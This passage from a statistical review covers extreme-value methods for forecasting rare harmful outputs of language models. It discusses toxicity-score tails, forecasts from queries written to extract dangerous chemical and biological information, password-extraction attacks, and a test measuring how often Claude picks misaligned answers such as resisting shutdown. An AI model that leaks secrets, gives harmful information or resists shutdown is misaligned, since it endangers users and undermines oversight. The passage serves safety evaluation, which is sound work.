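*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more strongly. Its guarantee covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes the example above but excludes power laws. The experiments add artificial heavy tails to the rewards and search for token sequences that exploit the reward model, so they test the new penalty but don't measure how common heavy tails are.

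Other researchers use tail estimates to choose among several completions. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes a normal tail and estimates its mean and standard deviation from the highest rewards. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate a separate tail index for each prompt with Hill's method. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and assume the probability of a reward within g of 1 is g^(1/κ).

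Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many completions score close to the maximum. On the reward scale, this tail is bounded, with ξ = −κ. A tail they call heavy therefore has a strongly negative ξ, whereas "heavy" usually means that ξ is positive.

### Five checks for comparing two models

Zhou's preprint tests whether ξ can reveal a difference between models that their average scores miss. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings, and Detoxify scored the completions. A pair of models had to pass five checks:

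1. Their mean scores are nearly equal. The 95% interval for the difference must lie entirely within ±0.10 on the logit scale.
2. The averages of their worst tenths are nearly equal, with the interval within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. An Anderson-Darling test doesn't reject the GPD for either model at the 5% level.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points, for example from the 97th percentile to the 95th or 99th.

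For a pair that passes, Zhou reports a difference in shape only if the two 95% intervals for ξ don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

The first two checks require evidence that the models are similar. A test that finds no difference is not enough, because with few prompts almost any pair of models would pass it.

### How many exceedances a comparison needs

The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k. For two independent models with the same k and roughly the same ξ, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

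(1 + ξ)·√(2/k)

A two-sided test at level α finds a difference when the estimates are more than z_α/2 standard errors apart. To do this with probability 1 − β, the true difference Δξ must be a further z_β standard errors above that cut-off:

Δξ ≥ (z_α/2 + z_β)·(1 + ξ)·√(2/k)

Solving for k gives Zhou's bound:

k ≥ 2·(z_α/2 + z_β)²·(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

At the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the factor 2·(1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7. Dividing by 0.10² gives 1,570 when ξ is near zero. The last two columns extend the calculation to ξ near 0.9, the value that toxicity probabilities suggest.

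| Difference in ξ | k per model, ξ near 0 | Prompts, top 5% | k per model, ξ near 0.9 | Prompts, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 22,700 | 453,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 5,670 | 113,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 1,420 | 28,400 |

Zhou capped each run at 30,000 prompts, which leaves 1,500 exceedances above the 95th percentile. That is almost enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models when ξ is near zero, which takes 1,570. Allowing for six comparisons among four models raises that requirement to about 2,420. When ξ is near 0.9, 1,500 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.19. An evaluator with 2,000 prompts and k = 100 exceedances could detect only a difference of about 0.40, even with ξ near zero.

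### A difference of 0.28 that was noise

In the pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The noise levels are fractions of the embeddings' typical size.

| Noise level | Estimate of ξ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.24 to 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.65 to 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.51 to 1.24 |

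With 30,000 prompts, the tail-shape estimates with noise at 0.25 and without noise were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. With fewer prompts, the estimate with noise was 0.28 higher, which could suggest that disturbing the model makes its tail heavier, but the larger sample does not show this.

The fit test did not detect this false positive. Its p-values in the pilot were between 0.61 and 0.86, far too high to reject the GPD. The test checks whether some GPD fits the excesses, and GPDs with quite different shapes can fit the same 100 values.

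However, comparing the two intervals should have prevented the mistake, because they overlap by about half their length. With k = 100 and ξ near 0.8, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, so a difference of 0.28 is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. Four independent estimates of the same ξ would on average span about 0.38 from lowest to highest, more than the pilot's did. The main lesson of this example is that estimates should be reported with their intervals.

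### Score ceilings and ties

Detoxify's toxicity score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Among Mistral-Nemo's completions above the 99th percentile, 14% scored above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95. With the threshold at that percentile, the estimate of ξ was −1.01, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.75.

Zhou explains this with a result about ties at the maximum. Suppose 1% of all scores equal 1. These tied scores make up a fifth of the exceedances above the 95th percentile, half of those above the 98th, and nearly all exceedances as the threshold rises further. According to the result, the maximum likelihood estimate then approaches −1, which corresponds to a uniform distribution between the threshold and the ceiling.

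Whether the estimate is exactly −1 depends on the software. The likelihood has no maximum when ξ is below −1 (see the section on maximum likelihood), so a search stops at −1 only if the program sets a limit there. Zhou's interval extends to −1.20, so the program evidently had no such limit. An estimate near −1 is best read as a sign that the scores have reached a ceiling.

Zhou's remedy is to fit the logits instead of the probabilities. This works only for scores below 1, because a probability of exactly 1 has no finite logit. A score stored as a 32-bit number rounds to 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, and a score rounded to two decimals becomes 1 at a logit of about 5.3. Where possible, an evaluator should save the classifier's raw output before it becomes a probability.

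The logit also cannot restore distinctions that the classifier never made. Zhou gives three Mistral-Nemo completions with scores between 0.9951 and 0.9978: a violent threat in a story, a sports fan's complaint and an argument full of quoted insults. Their logits range from 5.3 to 6.1, but a higher logit means only that Detoxify assigns the text a higher probability of being toxic, not that the text would do more harm. If we forecast that the highest-scoring of a million completions will have a logit of 10, we learn little more than that it will be plainly toxic.

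Transforming the scores doesn't help when a judge gives only whole marks from 1 to 10. If 60 of 2,000 completions receive a 10, the highest mark among a million completions will almost certainly also be 10. Counting still gives a good estimate of how often a 10 occurs, which here is 3% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. To forecast anything worse, the evaluator needs a judge that can distinguish between the 60 completions.

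### Heavy in probabilities, light in logits

Zhou's estimates look completely different on the two scales:

| Model | ξ, probabilities above 95th percentile | Fit test p | ξ, logits above 99th percentile | 95% interval | Fit test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | −0.13 to 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.055 | −0.23 to 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.099 | −0.22 to −0.01 | 0.83 |
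| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.179 | −0.27 to −0.09 | 0.25 |

The ceiling at 1 cannot by itself explain the large positive shape estimates at the 95th percentile, although Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and that the heavy-tailed estimates are an artifact of the ceiling. A ceiling makes a tail lighter, and the result about ties predicts a shape of −1, not 0.9. The ceiling can therefore explain Mistral-Nemo's estimate of −1.01 at the 99th percentile.

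Toxicity probabilities around the 95th percentile in the Qwen pilot were far below 1, where a probability is approximately the exponential of its logit. An exponential tail in the logits with a mean excess near 0.9 would therefore give ξ near 0.9 on the probability scale, so the heavy tail in the probabilities and the light tail in the logits could both be correct descriptions of the same scores.

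Zhou does not report the logit-scale σ at the 95th percentile, which is needed to tell whether the heavy-tailed estimates are an artifact. A σ near 1 would be enough to explain them without one, while a σ near 0.2 would mean that something else produced them.

The published figures for Mistral-Nemo allow a rough estimate at higher thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 increases its logit by 0.75 and reduces the share of scores above it from 14% to 9%. If the tail is exponential, its mean excess is 0.75/log(14/9), or about 1.7. This suggests that the logits are spread widely enough to look heavy-tailed as probabilities. However, the estimate uses two rounded percentages from one model at a much higher level, so it isn't conclusive.

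The scale and the threshold also change together in the table. A fit is more likely to pass the test with 300 exceedances than with 1,500, so the better p-values are not entirely due to the logits. Still, forecasts made on the logit scale always convert back to probabilities below 1, which is a good reason to prefer that scale.

Tails that are light on the logit scale are not necessarily exponential. The intervals for the shape parameter exclude zero, the value for an exponential tail, for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Normally distributed logits would give a shape of about −0.09 at this threshold, close to the estimates for the two Llama models.

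### A difference at one threshold

After switching to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile. One of these 30 comparisons, between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, passed the first four checks and failed only the stability check. The intervals didn't overlap, and the estimates differed by 0.139. Zhou attributes the apparent difference to trying several thresholds and picking the best.

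With 30 comparisons, a false positive is a real danger. But the stability check is weak evidence of one, because a model whose tail is an exact GPD would often fail it. Thresholds at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles leave 1,500, 900 and 300 exceedances. When ξ is near zero, the variance of the difference between two estimates from overlapping samples is 1 divided by the smaller k, minus 1 divided by the larger. The following figures are arithmetic from this formula and do not appear in the preprint:

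| Change in threshold | Standard error of the change in ξ | Chance of a change below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 97th to 95th percentile | √(1/900 − 1/1,500) = 0.021 | 98% |
| 97th to 99th percentile | √(1/300 − 1/900) = 0.047 | 71% |

The two changes are uncorrelated in large samples, so a model passes both comparisons with probability 0.98 × 0.71, or about 70%. Both models in a pair pass with probability 49%, so a fixed tolerance of 0.05 would reject about half of all pairs with perfectly stable tails.

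The published estimates also contradict part of the explanation. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimate at the 97th percentile differs by more than 0.05 from those at both the 95th and the 99th, but the published values at the 97th and 99th are 0.008 and −0.004, a difference of 0.012. If the estimate at the 95th percentile differs from the one at the 97th by more than 0.05, the difference is more than two standard errors, so the shape may really change between those percentiles.

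Zhou adds that Qwen's estimate lies well within its noise, because its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds from the 70th to above the 98th percentile. Sampling noise is much smaller, with a standard error for ξ near zero of about 0.01 at the 70th percentile and 0.03 at the 97th. Most of the spread must therefore come from changes in the fitted shape as the threshold moves out of the bulk of the scores.

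The difference of 0.139 is about three standard errors. Multiplying its p-value by 30, the usual conservative correction for 30 comparisons, gives about 0.05, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. In the stability check at the 99th percentile, the two models still differed by 0.095 in the same direction, though with a standard error of 0.08. This check gives little reason to attribute the difference to chance.

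### A verdict from 300 exceedances

Zhou had planned to report results for probabilities above the 95th percentile, but the final conclusion uses logits above the 99th. Zhou acknowledges making this choice after seeing the data, and explains that all four models passed both the fit test and the stability check only with logits above the 99th percentile.

A 99th-percentile threshold leaves 300 exceedances from 30,000 prompts, below the minimum of 500 in the third check, so no pair could have passed all five checks there. The stability check also cannot be completed at the 98th or 99th percentile, because raising the threshold by two percentage points would leave no scores above it.

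With 300 exceedances and ξ near zero, an ordinary test can reliably detect a difference in ξ of about 0.23. Zhou's requirement that the intervals don't overlap is stricter and raises the detectable difference to about 0.30, three times the smallest difference the study was meant to find.

Only one pair, again Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, passed both similarity checks. Mistral-Nemo's mean and worst-tenth average were 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the other models, and the worst-tenth averages in the remaining two pairs could differ by more than the tolerance. Three pairs passed when the tolerances were doubled, and none passed when they were halved. No pair met the criteria for a difference in shape.

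Zhou treats the result as a failure to detect a large enough difference in the one available pair, not as proof that no difference exists. That reading is sound because the study had too little data at its final threshold to show that the shapes are the same. The study does show how easily an analyst can produce a difference in shape.

### A second scorer and synthetic data

To check that the results were not specific to Detoxify, Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable their tokens were under Qwen2.5-3B. The score is the average negative log-probability per token, and it has no upper limit. At the 95th percentile, ξ ranged from −0.35 for Qwen to 0.13 for Mistral-Nemo, and the two models' intervals were far apart.

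The fit test rejected the GPD for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles, so these estimates do not reliably describe a tail. The highest-scoring completions included a stray end marker and a piece of web-page code. Zhou concludes that the tail mixes different kinds of text, which no single GPD fits. Qwen also judged its own completions. Zhou's sampling settings excluded Qwen's least likely tokens, which probably shortened its tail compared with those of the other models.

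An evaluator should read the highest-scoring completions before fitting anything, because this scorer gives high scores to surprising text, which is not necessarily harmful. Even a good GPD fit would not have made the score a measure of risk.

Zhou also used simulated data to test the two criteria for reporting a difference. Each of the 80 trials per setting drew one sample from an exponential tail and another from a GPD whose ξ was higher by a known amount.

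| True difference in ξ | How often the criteria reported a difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most 4% |
| 0.05 | At most 9% |
| 0.10 | Levelled off near 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% at k = 1,000, 90% at k = 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 61% at k = 500, 94% at k = 1,000 |

When the true difference is exactly 0.10, more data cannot raise the rate much above half, because about half of the estimated differences fall below the required 0.10. Zhou therefore recommends planning for a true difference about 1.5 times the smallest one worth reporting.

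The simulation shows that the criteria seldom produce false differences when the GPD is exact. It does not test the checks for similarity, fit or stability, and the stability check decided the comparison at the 97th percentile. Zhou acknowledges that the full set of checks has never confirmed a genuine difference on real model scores.

### Response lengths and whole-curve fit

Several of Zhou's checks examine the exceedances directly. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead judged their models mainly by how well a curve matched all the data. Their paper, *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, studied the number of words in GPT-4o's answers, using 14,301 question-answer pairs at two sampling temperatures. Length is not a risk score, but the sample is close in size to that of a model evaluation.

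They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which extreme value theory derives for the maximum of a large block of observations. Jiao and colleagues fitted it to every response, so the theory doesn't justify it here and it serves only as a flexible curve. They then replaced the part above a threshold with a GPD, and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the cumulative distribution that the curve explains. The figures for the 7,356 ordinary prompts at temperature 0.7 are:

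| Model | R² | GPD shape ξ | GPD scale σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate tail | 0.998 | – | – |
| GPD above 95th percentile | 0.9993 | 0.362 | 50.3 words |
| GPD above 97th percentile | 0.9995 | 0.183 | 75.4 words |

Such a high R² is almost no evidence of how well a model fits the tail. A curve that is perfect below the 95th percentile but gives zero probability to anything longer would have an R² of 0.9995, as good as the best model in the table. Its error in the cumulative distribution falls from 0.05 at the 95th percentile to zero at the top, so the average squared error over all responses is 0.05 × 0.05²/3, or about 0.00004, while the variance of the cumulative distribution is 1/12. A curve that cuts off everything above the 99th percentile would have an R² of 0.999996.

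The two GPD fits have almost the same R² but give very different forecasts. The fit above the 95th percentile (108.7 words) predicts that one response in a million will be longer than about 7,000 words. The fit above the 97th percentile (about 137 words, estimated from the first fit) predicts about 2,400 words for the same frequency.

Comparing the predicted and observed numbers of very long responses is more informative. The longest response was 680 words. The fit above the 95th percentile predicts about four longer than that, and the chance of seeing none under that fit is about 2%. The fit above the 97th percentile predicts about two, which makes the chance about 11%. Both fits are possible, but the one above the 95th percentile, which has the heavier tail, looks doubtful at the lengths that matter most for extrapolation.

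Jiao and colleagues chose the 97th percentile by minimising a combination of the squared error and |ξ|, plus a smaller penalty. At the 95th percentile, the |ξ| term was about 200 times as large as the error term, so the rule mainly selects the threshold with the lightest-looking tail, even if another threshold fits better.

They also appear to have misread the sign of the shape parameter in the distribution without a separate tail. They fitted it with the Python library SciPy, obtained c = −0.41 and concluded that response lengths have an upper limit. According to SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, a negative c means a lower limit and no upper one, and other software uses the opposite sign. In the notation used here, ξ is therefore +0.41, which means a heavy tail and agrees with the positive GPD estimate above the 95th percentile.

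The reported maximum lengths show the error. For ordinary prompts at temperature 0, the fitted curve has a location of 25.60 words and a scale of 13.56. Adding 13.56/0.411 to 25.60 gives 58.6 words, the maximum that Jiao and colleagues report, but the longest answer they observed under those conditions had 741 words.

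## Forecasts from the ten highest scores, checked on held-out queries

Jones and colleagues made the forecasts in the opening section by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. Their forecasts for the worst held-out query were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They used ten scores at every evaluation size and report no forecasts from fewer or more. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later analysed the same estimator in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, and their results help show the drawbacks of using ten scores.

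### From probabilities to a straight line

The method converts each query's elicitation probability p (the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour) into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. It is −2.2 when p is 0.0001, −1.5 when p is 0.01, 0.37 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. With n evaluation queries, the forecast for N deployment queries takes three steps:

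1. Take the ten highest values of ψ and estimate the share of queries above each one. Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a figure in the original paper that the i-th highest gets i/(n + 1).
2. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by least squares, where S is that share.
3. Extend the line to the level that one query in N exceeds, called Q(N).

At that level S is 1/N, so −log N = a·Q(N) + b, and therefore

Q(N) = −(log N + b)/a

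The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(N))). Jones and colleagues print the formula with log N − b in the bracket, which is a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.

Suppose an evaluation with 1,000 queries gives a = −2 and b = −11.51. On this line, one query in 1,000 exceeds ψ = −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005. For 100,000 queries, log N is 11.51, so Q(N) is 0 and the forecast probability is 0.37. The printed formula would give 0.99999.

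A straight line in log S means an exponential tail, so the method fixes the shape at zero on the ψ scale. Jones and colleagues motivate this scale by analogy with language model training, where the log of the average loss changes roughly in proportion to the log of the computation used. Trying more queries is a little like optimising for longer, so the best ψ found might grow in proportion to log N. They offer this intuition without proof.

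### The slope as an estimate of ξ

The line is also a tail-index estimate for another variable. Since e^ψ equals −1/log p, an exponential tail in ψ with mean excess −1/a is a power law in −1/log p, with

ξ = −1/a

In the example, ξ is 0.5. Hill's estimator, applied to −1/log p, gives another estimate of ξ from the same scores. The logarithm of −1/log p is ψ, so the Hill estimate is the average amount by which the ten highest ψ exceed the eleventh (their mean excess).

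With ten scores, the Hill estimate has a standard error of about 32% of ξ (1/√10). The i-th gap between successive log scores, multiplied by i, has mean ξ, and Hill's method averages these products with equal weights (see the section on the Hill estimator). Log-rank regression is noisier because, in large samples, it weights the i-th product in proportion to log(k/i), so the top few gaps count most. This doubles the variance, making the relative standard error √(2/k), or 45% when k is 10. The large-sample formula seems adequate even for so few scores, because figures in Schwarzer and Niekum's appendix imply a standard deviation of about 43% of the average estimate.

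Changing the estimate of ξ by one Hill standard error, from 0.5 to 0.34 or 0.66, changes the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.37 to 0.05 or 0.72. With the regression's standard error, the two forecasts are 0.02 and 0.78. A developer could read 0.02 as a rare problem and 0.78 as a query that usually succeeds.

### Ten scores from 100 queries or from 1,000

The evaluations had between 100 and 1,000 queries, so the ten highest scores were the top 10% in the smallest evaluation and the top 1% in the largest. The next table compares using ten scores with using the best k for Hill's estimator, calculated from the earlier error formula with β = 1.

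| Evaluation queries | Share in the top ten | Best k, ρ = −1 | Best k, ρ = −1/2 | Best k, ρ = −1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 126 | 47 | 21 |

Using the ten highest scores is reasonable for 100 queries if the tail approaches its limit slowly. For 1,000 queries, ten is too few in every column. If ρ is −1, the error in ξ from ten scores is about three times the lowest possible. The best k for regression would be larger than these values, because regression estimates are noisier.

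As the evaluation grows, using a fixed number of scores reduces the bias but not the noise, the reverse of using a fixed percentage. The bias shrinks because the threshold moves further into the tail. With a million queries, the relative standard error of the slope would still be 45%, so the estimate of ξ never converges. The forecast can still improve, because a larger evaluation shortens the extrapolation.

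### Results on held-out queries

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In the main results, p was the probability of the model producing one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate exactly from its token probabilities without sampling answers.

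They split the queries into evaluation and deployment sets, forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, and compared it with the actual highest value. The comparison method fitted a normal curve to all the ψ values. They call it log-normal because it makes −log p follow a lognormal distribution. The table gives the mean absolute error in powers of ten, averaged over the nine deployment sizes.

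| Evaluation queries | Line through the ten highest | Normal curve through all ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

The overall average errors are 1.7 and 2.4 powers of ten, or factors of about 50 and 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. Only 34% of the line's forecasts were too low.

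These averages rest on fewer independent tests than the number of settings suggests. When the deployment set has 50,000 queries or more, 100,000 queries allow only one split for each substance and model, so each such setting has at most 76 forecasts. Different settings also reuse many of the same queries.

Larger evaluations reduced the forecast error even though k stayed at ten. One reason is the shorter extrapolation, but the error also fell when the deployment set was always 100 times the size of the evaluation, from 2.15 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.84 with 200 and 1.71 with 500. Jones and colleagues suggest that the ten highest scores from a larger evaluation are more likely to lie in the extreme tail. Measuring the error in log p may also explain some of the drop. A small error in ψ produces an error in log p that is |log p| times as large, and |log p| is smaller for the worst of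 50,000 queries than for the worst of 10,000.

A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. The probability p was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The mean absolute error in p was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the normal curve. But on many questions the model had already chosen the misaligned answer during the evaluation, which left little to forecast. Where no evaluation prompt had a probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the line's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer needs a forecast.

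### Why ten noisy scores can beat the whole sample

A curve fitted to every score follows the bulk of the scores and can miss the tail. A line fitted to only the ten highest scores avoids much of this bias but is noisier.

A third set of results separates noise from bias in the forecasts. Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query's p would exceed a high level such as 0.5, using the probability of a single key word in the harmful sentence. They repeated each forecast with 1,000 randomly chosen evaluation sets. Averaging those forecasts removes most of the noise but leaves the bias.

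| Method | Mean error of single forecasts | Mean error of averaged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten highest | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Normal curve through all ψ | 3.66 | 3.45 |

Averaging the forecasts halved the line's error, so about half of that error was noise. Averaging barely changed the normal curve's error, so nearly all of that error was bias. An evaluator with only one sample cannot average in this way, but the line's single forecasts were still far more accurate than the normal curve's here.

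A curve fitted to the whole sample can give better forecasts than a line fitted to the ten highest scores if the curve's shape is nearly right. In the experiment with system prompts, Jones and colleagues also combined the answers to ten questions into one score per prompt. The normal curve then had a lower absolute error than the line, 0.056 compared with 0.073, although the line still had the lower error when measured in powers of ten. Combining several answers may bring the scores closer to a normal distribution, which would remove most of the curve's disadvantage.

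These comparisons support fitting the top scores instead of the bulk. They give no reason to prefer ten scores to 30 or 50.

### What the choice of ten costs

Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that, for an exactly exponential tail, the line's forecast of ψ from ten scores is on average about 1.5ξ above the highest deployment score when the deployment set is 100 times the size of the evaluation set. That error is equivalent to forecasting for 4.6 times as many queries as planned.

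The forecasts tend to be too high partly because of the estimated shares i/(n + 1). The highest of n scores typically lies further out in the tail than its share of 1/(n + 1) implies, so the fitted line rises too fast. Treating log S as the response and then solving the line for ψ raises the forecast further. These errors may explain why the forecasts in the main experiment were usually too high. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, with an exactly exponential tail, about 40% of forecasts would be too low, close to the 34% observed.

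The bias is easy to remove, and the same ten scores can support a better forecast. For 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, Schwarzer and Niekum give these mean squared errors for an exponential tail, in units of ξ²:

| Forecast from the ten highest scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Line as fitted by Jones and colleagues | 10.4 |
| Same line, read slightly less far out to remove the bias | 7.3 |
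| Best unbiased forecast | 5.5 |
| Lowest possible for any forecast that shifts and scales with the scores | 5.1 |

About 1.6 of each figure comes from chance in the deployment set, which no method can predict. The best unbiased forecast starts from the tenth-highest score and adds a multiple of the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. This is Hill's method applied to −1/log p. An evaluator who trusts the straight line therefore has good reason to use the mean excess of ψ instead of regression.

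Using more scores would also reduce the noise if the tail were exponential. An evaluation with 1,000 queries gave the earlier forecast of 0.37 for 100,000 queries. The next table shows how that forecast changes when ξ is one standard error higher or lower and the rest of the fit is held fixed.

| Scores used | Hill | Log-rank regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.72 | 0.02 to 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.16 to 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.63 |
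| 200 | 0.24 to 0.49 | 0.21 to 0.53 |

Real tails curve, so a larger k can add more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise. Schwarzer and Niekum varied k from 10 to 500 on two scores from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest score in sets ten times larger. For reply length, the average error stayed close to the value predicted for an exponential tail. For the score measuring how improbable a reply's words were, the forecast was too high by 1.1 times the tail's local scale at k = 10 and by 6.7 times at k = 500.

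The best k therefore depends on the score, as it did in the simulations with other estimators. A later experiment with 250 evaluation prompts used k = 50, because even an exactly straight tail gives a large forecast error when k is small. Fitting the top 20% of scores usually means a low threshold, but with only 250 prompts, a higher threshold leaves few scores to fit.

### Why forecasts can be much too low

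The tendency to err on the side of caution did not carry over to another set of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open-weight models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 evaluation prompts was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246 and showed no consistent trend with model size.

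The error went the other way when they applied the method to toxicity ratings from Detoxify, the classifier in Zhou's study, after converting the ratings to ψ. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecast was too high by an average of 2.5 times the tail's local scale, about three times the bias expected from an exponential tail. They suggest that the highest ratings were close to an upper limit, which a straight line would overshoot.

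A forecast can be too low because the tail is heavier than the line assumes, or because the evaluation happens to miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum studied the second problem by telling a model to keep a password secret and sending it prompts designed to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were highly effective attacks found by an optimisation algorithm. A set of 44 evaluation prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while the 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one. In one case the forecast was too low by ten orders of magnitude.

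No choice of k can correct this, because the 40 highest scores all come from the ordinary prompts. Fitting a GPD instead of a line doesn't help either. The construction by Gösgens and colleagues, described in the section on the Hill estimator, showed that the problem remains with 2,000 prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error on the deployment set. They block adjustments that would directly raise a prompt's risk score, to stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

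With new passwords, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest probability of a leak. On toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts damaged the models so badly that most replies were asterisks. A gentler version kept replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, with better forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The method needs access to the model's weights and scores for a large training set, so an outside evaluator with a single set of 2,000 scores could not use it. It suits a developer who will make many forecasts from small evaluations.

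### Probabilities estimated from samples

The main results used exact probabilities for one fixed sentence. A harmful answer can take many forms, so in practice an evaluator has to estimate each query's p by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. The queries with the highest estimates tend to be those whose samples happened to contain more harmful answers than expected from their true p.

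As an extreme example, suppose every query has a true p of 0.01, and an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries. On average, about three queries will produce five or more harmful answers and another 15 will produce four. If the ten highest estimates are three of 0.05 and seven of 0.04, the line through them gives a forecast p of 0.11 for the worst of 100,000 queries. That is more than ten times the true value, and the slope is due only to sampling noise.

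The distortion is smaller when the top queries score well above the rest. An estimate of 0.30 from 100 answers has a standard error of 0.05, so few ordinary queries could exceed it by chance. A query with no harmful answers has an estimate of zero, which makes ψ minus infinity. Fitting the line therefore requires at least ten queries with a harmful answer, and many of those may have tied estimates.

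Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku in this more realistic setting with 10,000 queries. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. They sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer. Their worst-query forecasts had a mean error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation. The absolute error is 0.12 in the appendix and 0.172 in the main text.

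This error is much smaller than the 1.7 in the main experiment, but the two are not directly comparable. The probabilities here were much higher, which reduces errors measured in powers of ten, and the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries. The values treated as true were also estimates from the same sampling process, so chance could raise both the forecast and the value used to check it.

The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest p was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment. This measures the share of real problems the method caught, but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

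As a simple precaution, the evaluator can rank queries with one batch of answers, then sample a second batch for the leading queries and estimate their probabilities from that batch alone. Chance errors that raised some queries in the ranking then don't carry over into the estimates. The ranking may still leave out some queries that belong in the top ten, so the second batch should cover more than ten queries.

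Estimating very small probabilities takes far more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when sampled once per query, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per query. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%, so even after 10,000 samples per query, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was still zero for about 257 of the 313 queries.

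Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model.

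This matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. They also say that extreme value theory lets them use such estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

Better estimates of p make the top ranks more reliable, but the evaluator still has to choose k. They can also introduce a new error, because a single answer with a very large weight could put an ordinary query in the top ten. An evaluator should check whether any of the leading estimates depends on one or two answers. Angell and colleagues also found that even harmless rewording could change a query's probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an evaluation with one version of each query may miss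 much of the variation that users will introduce.
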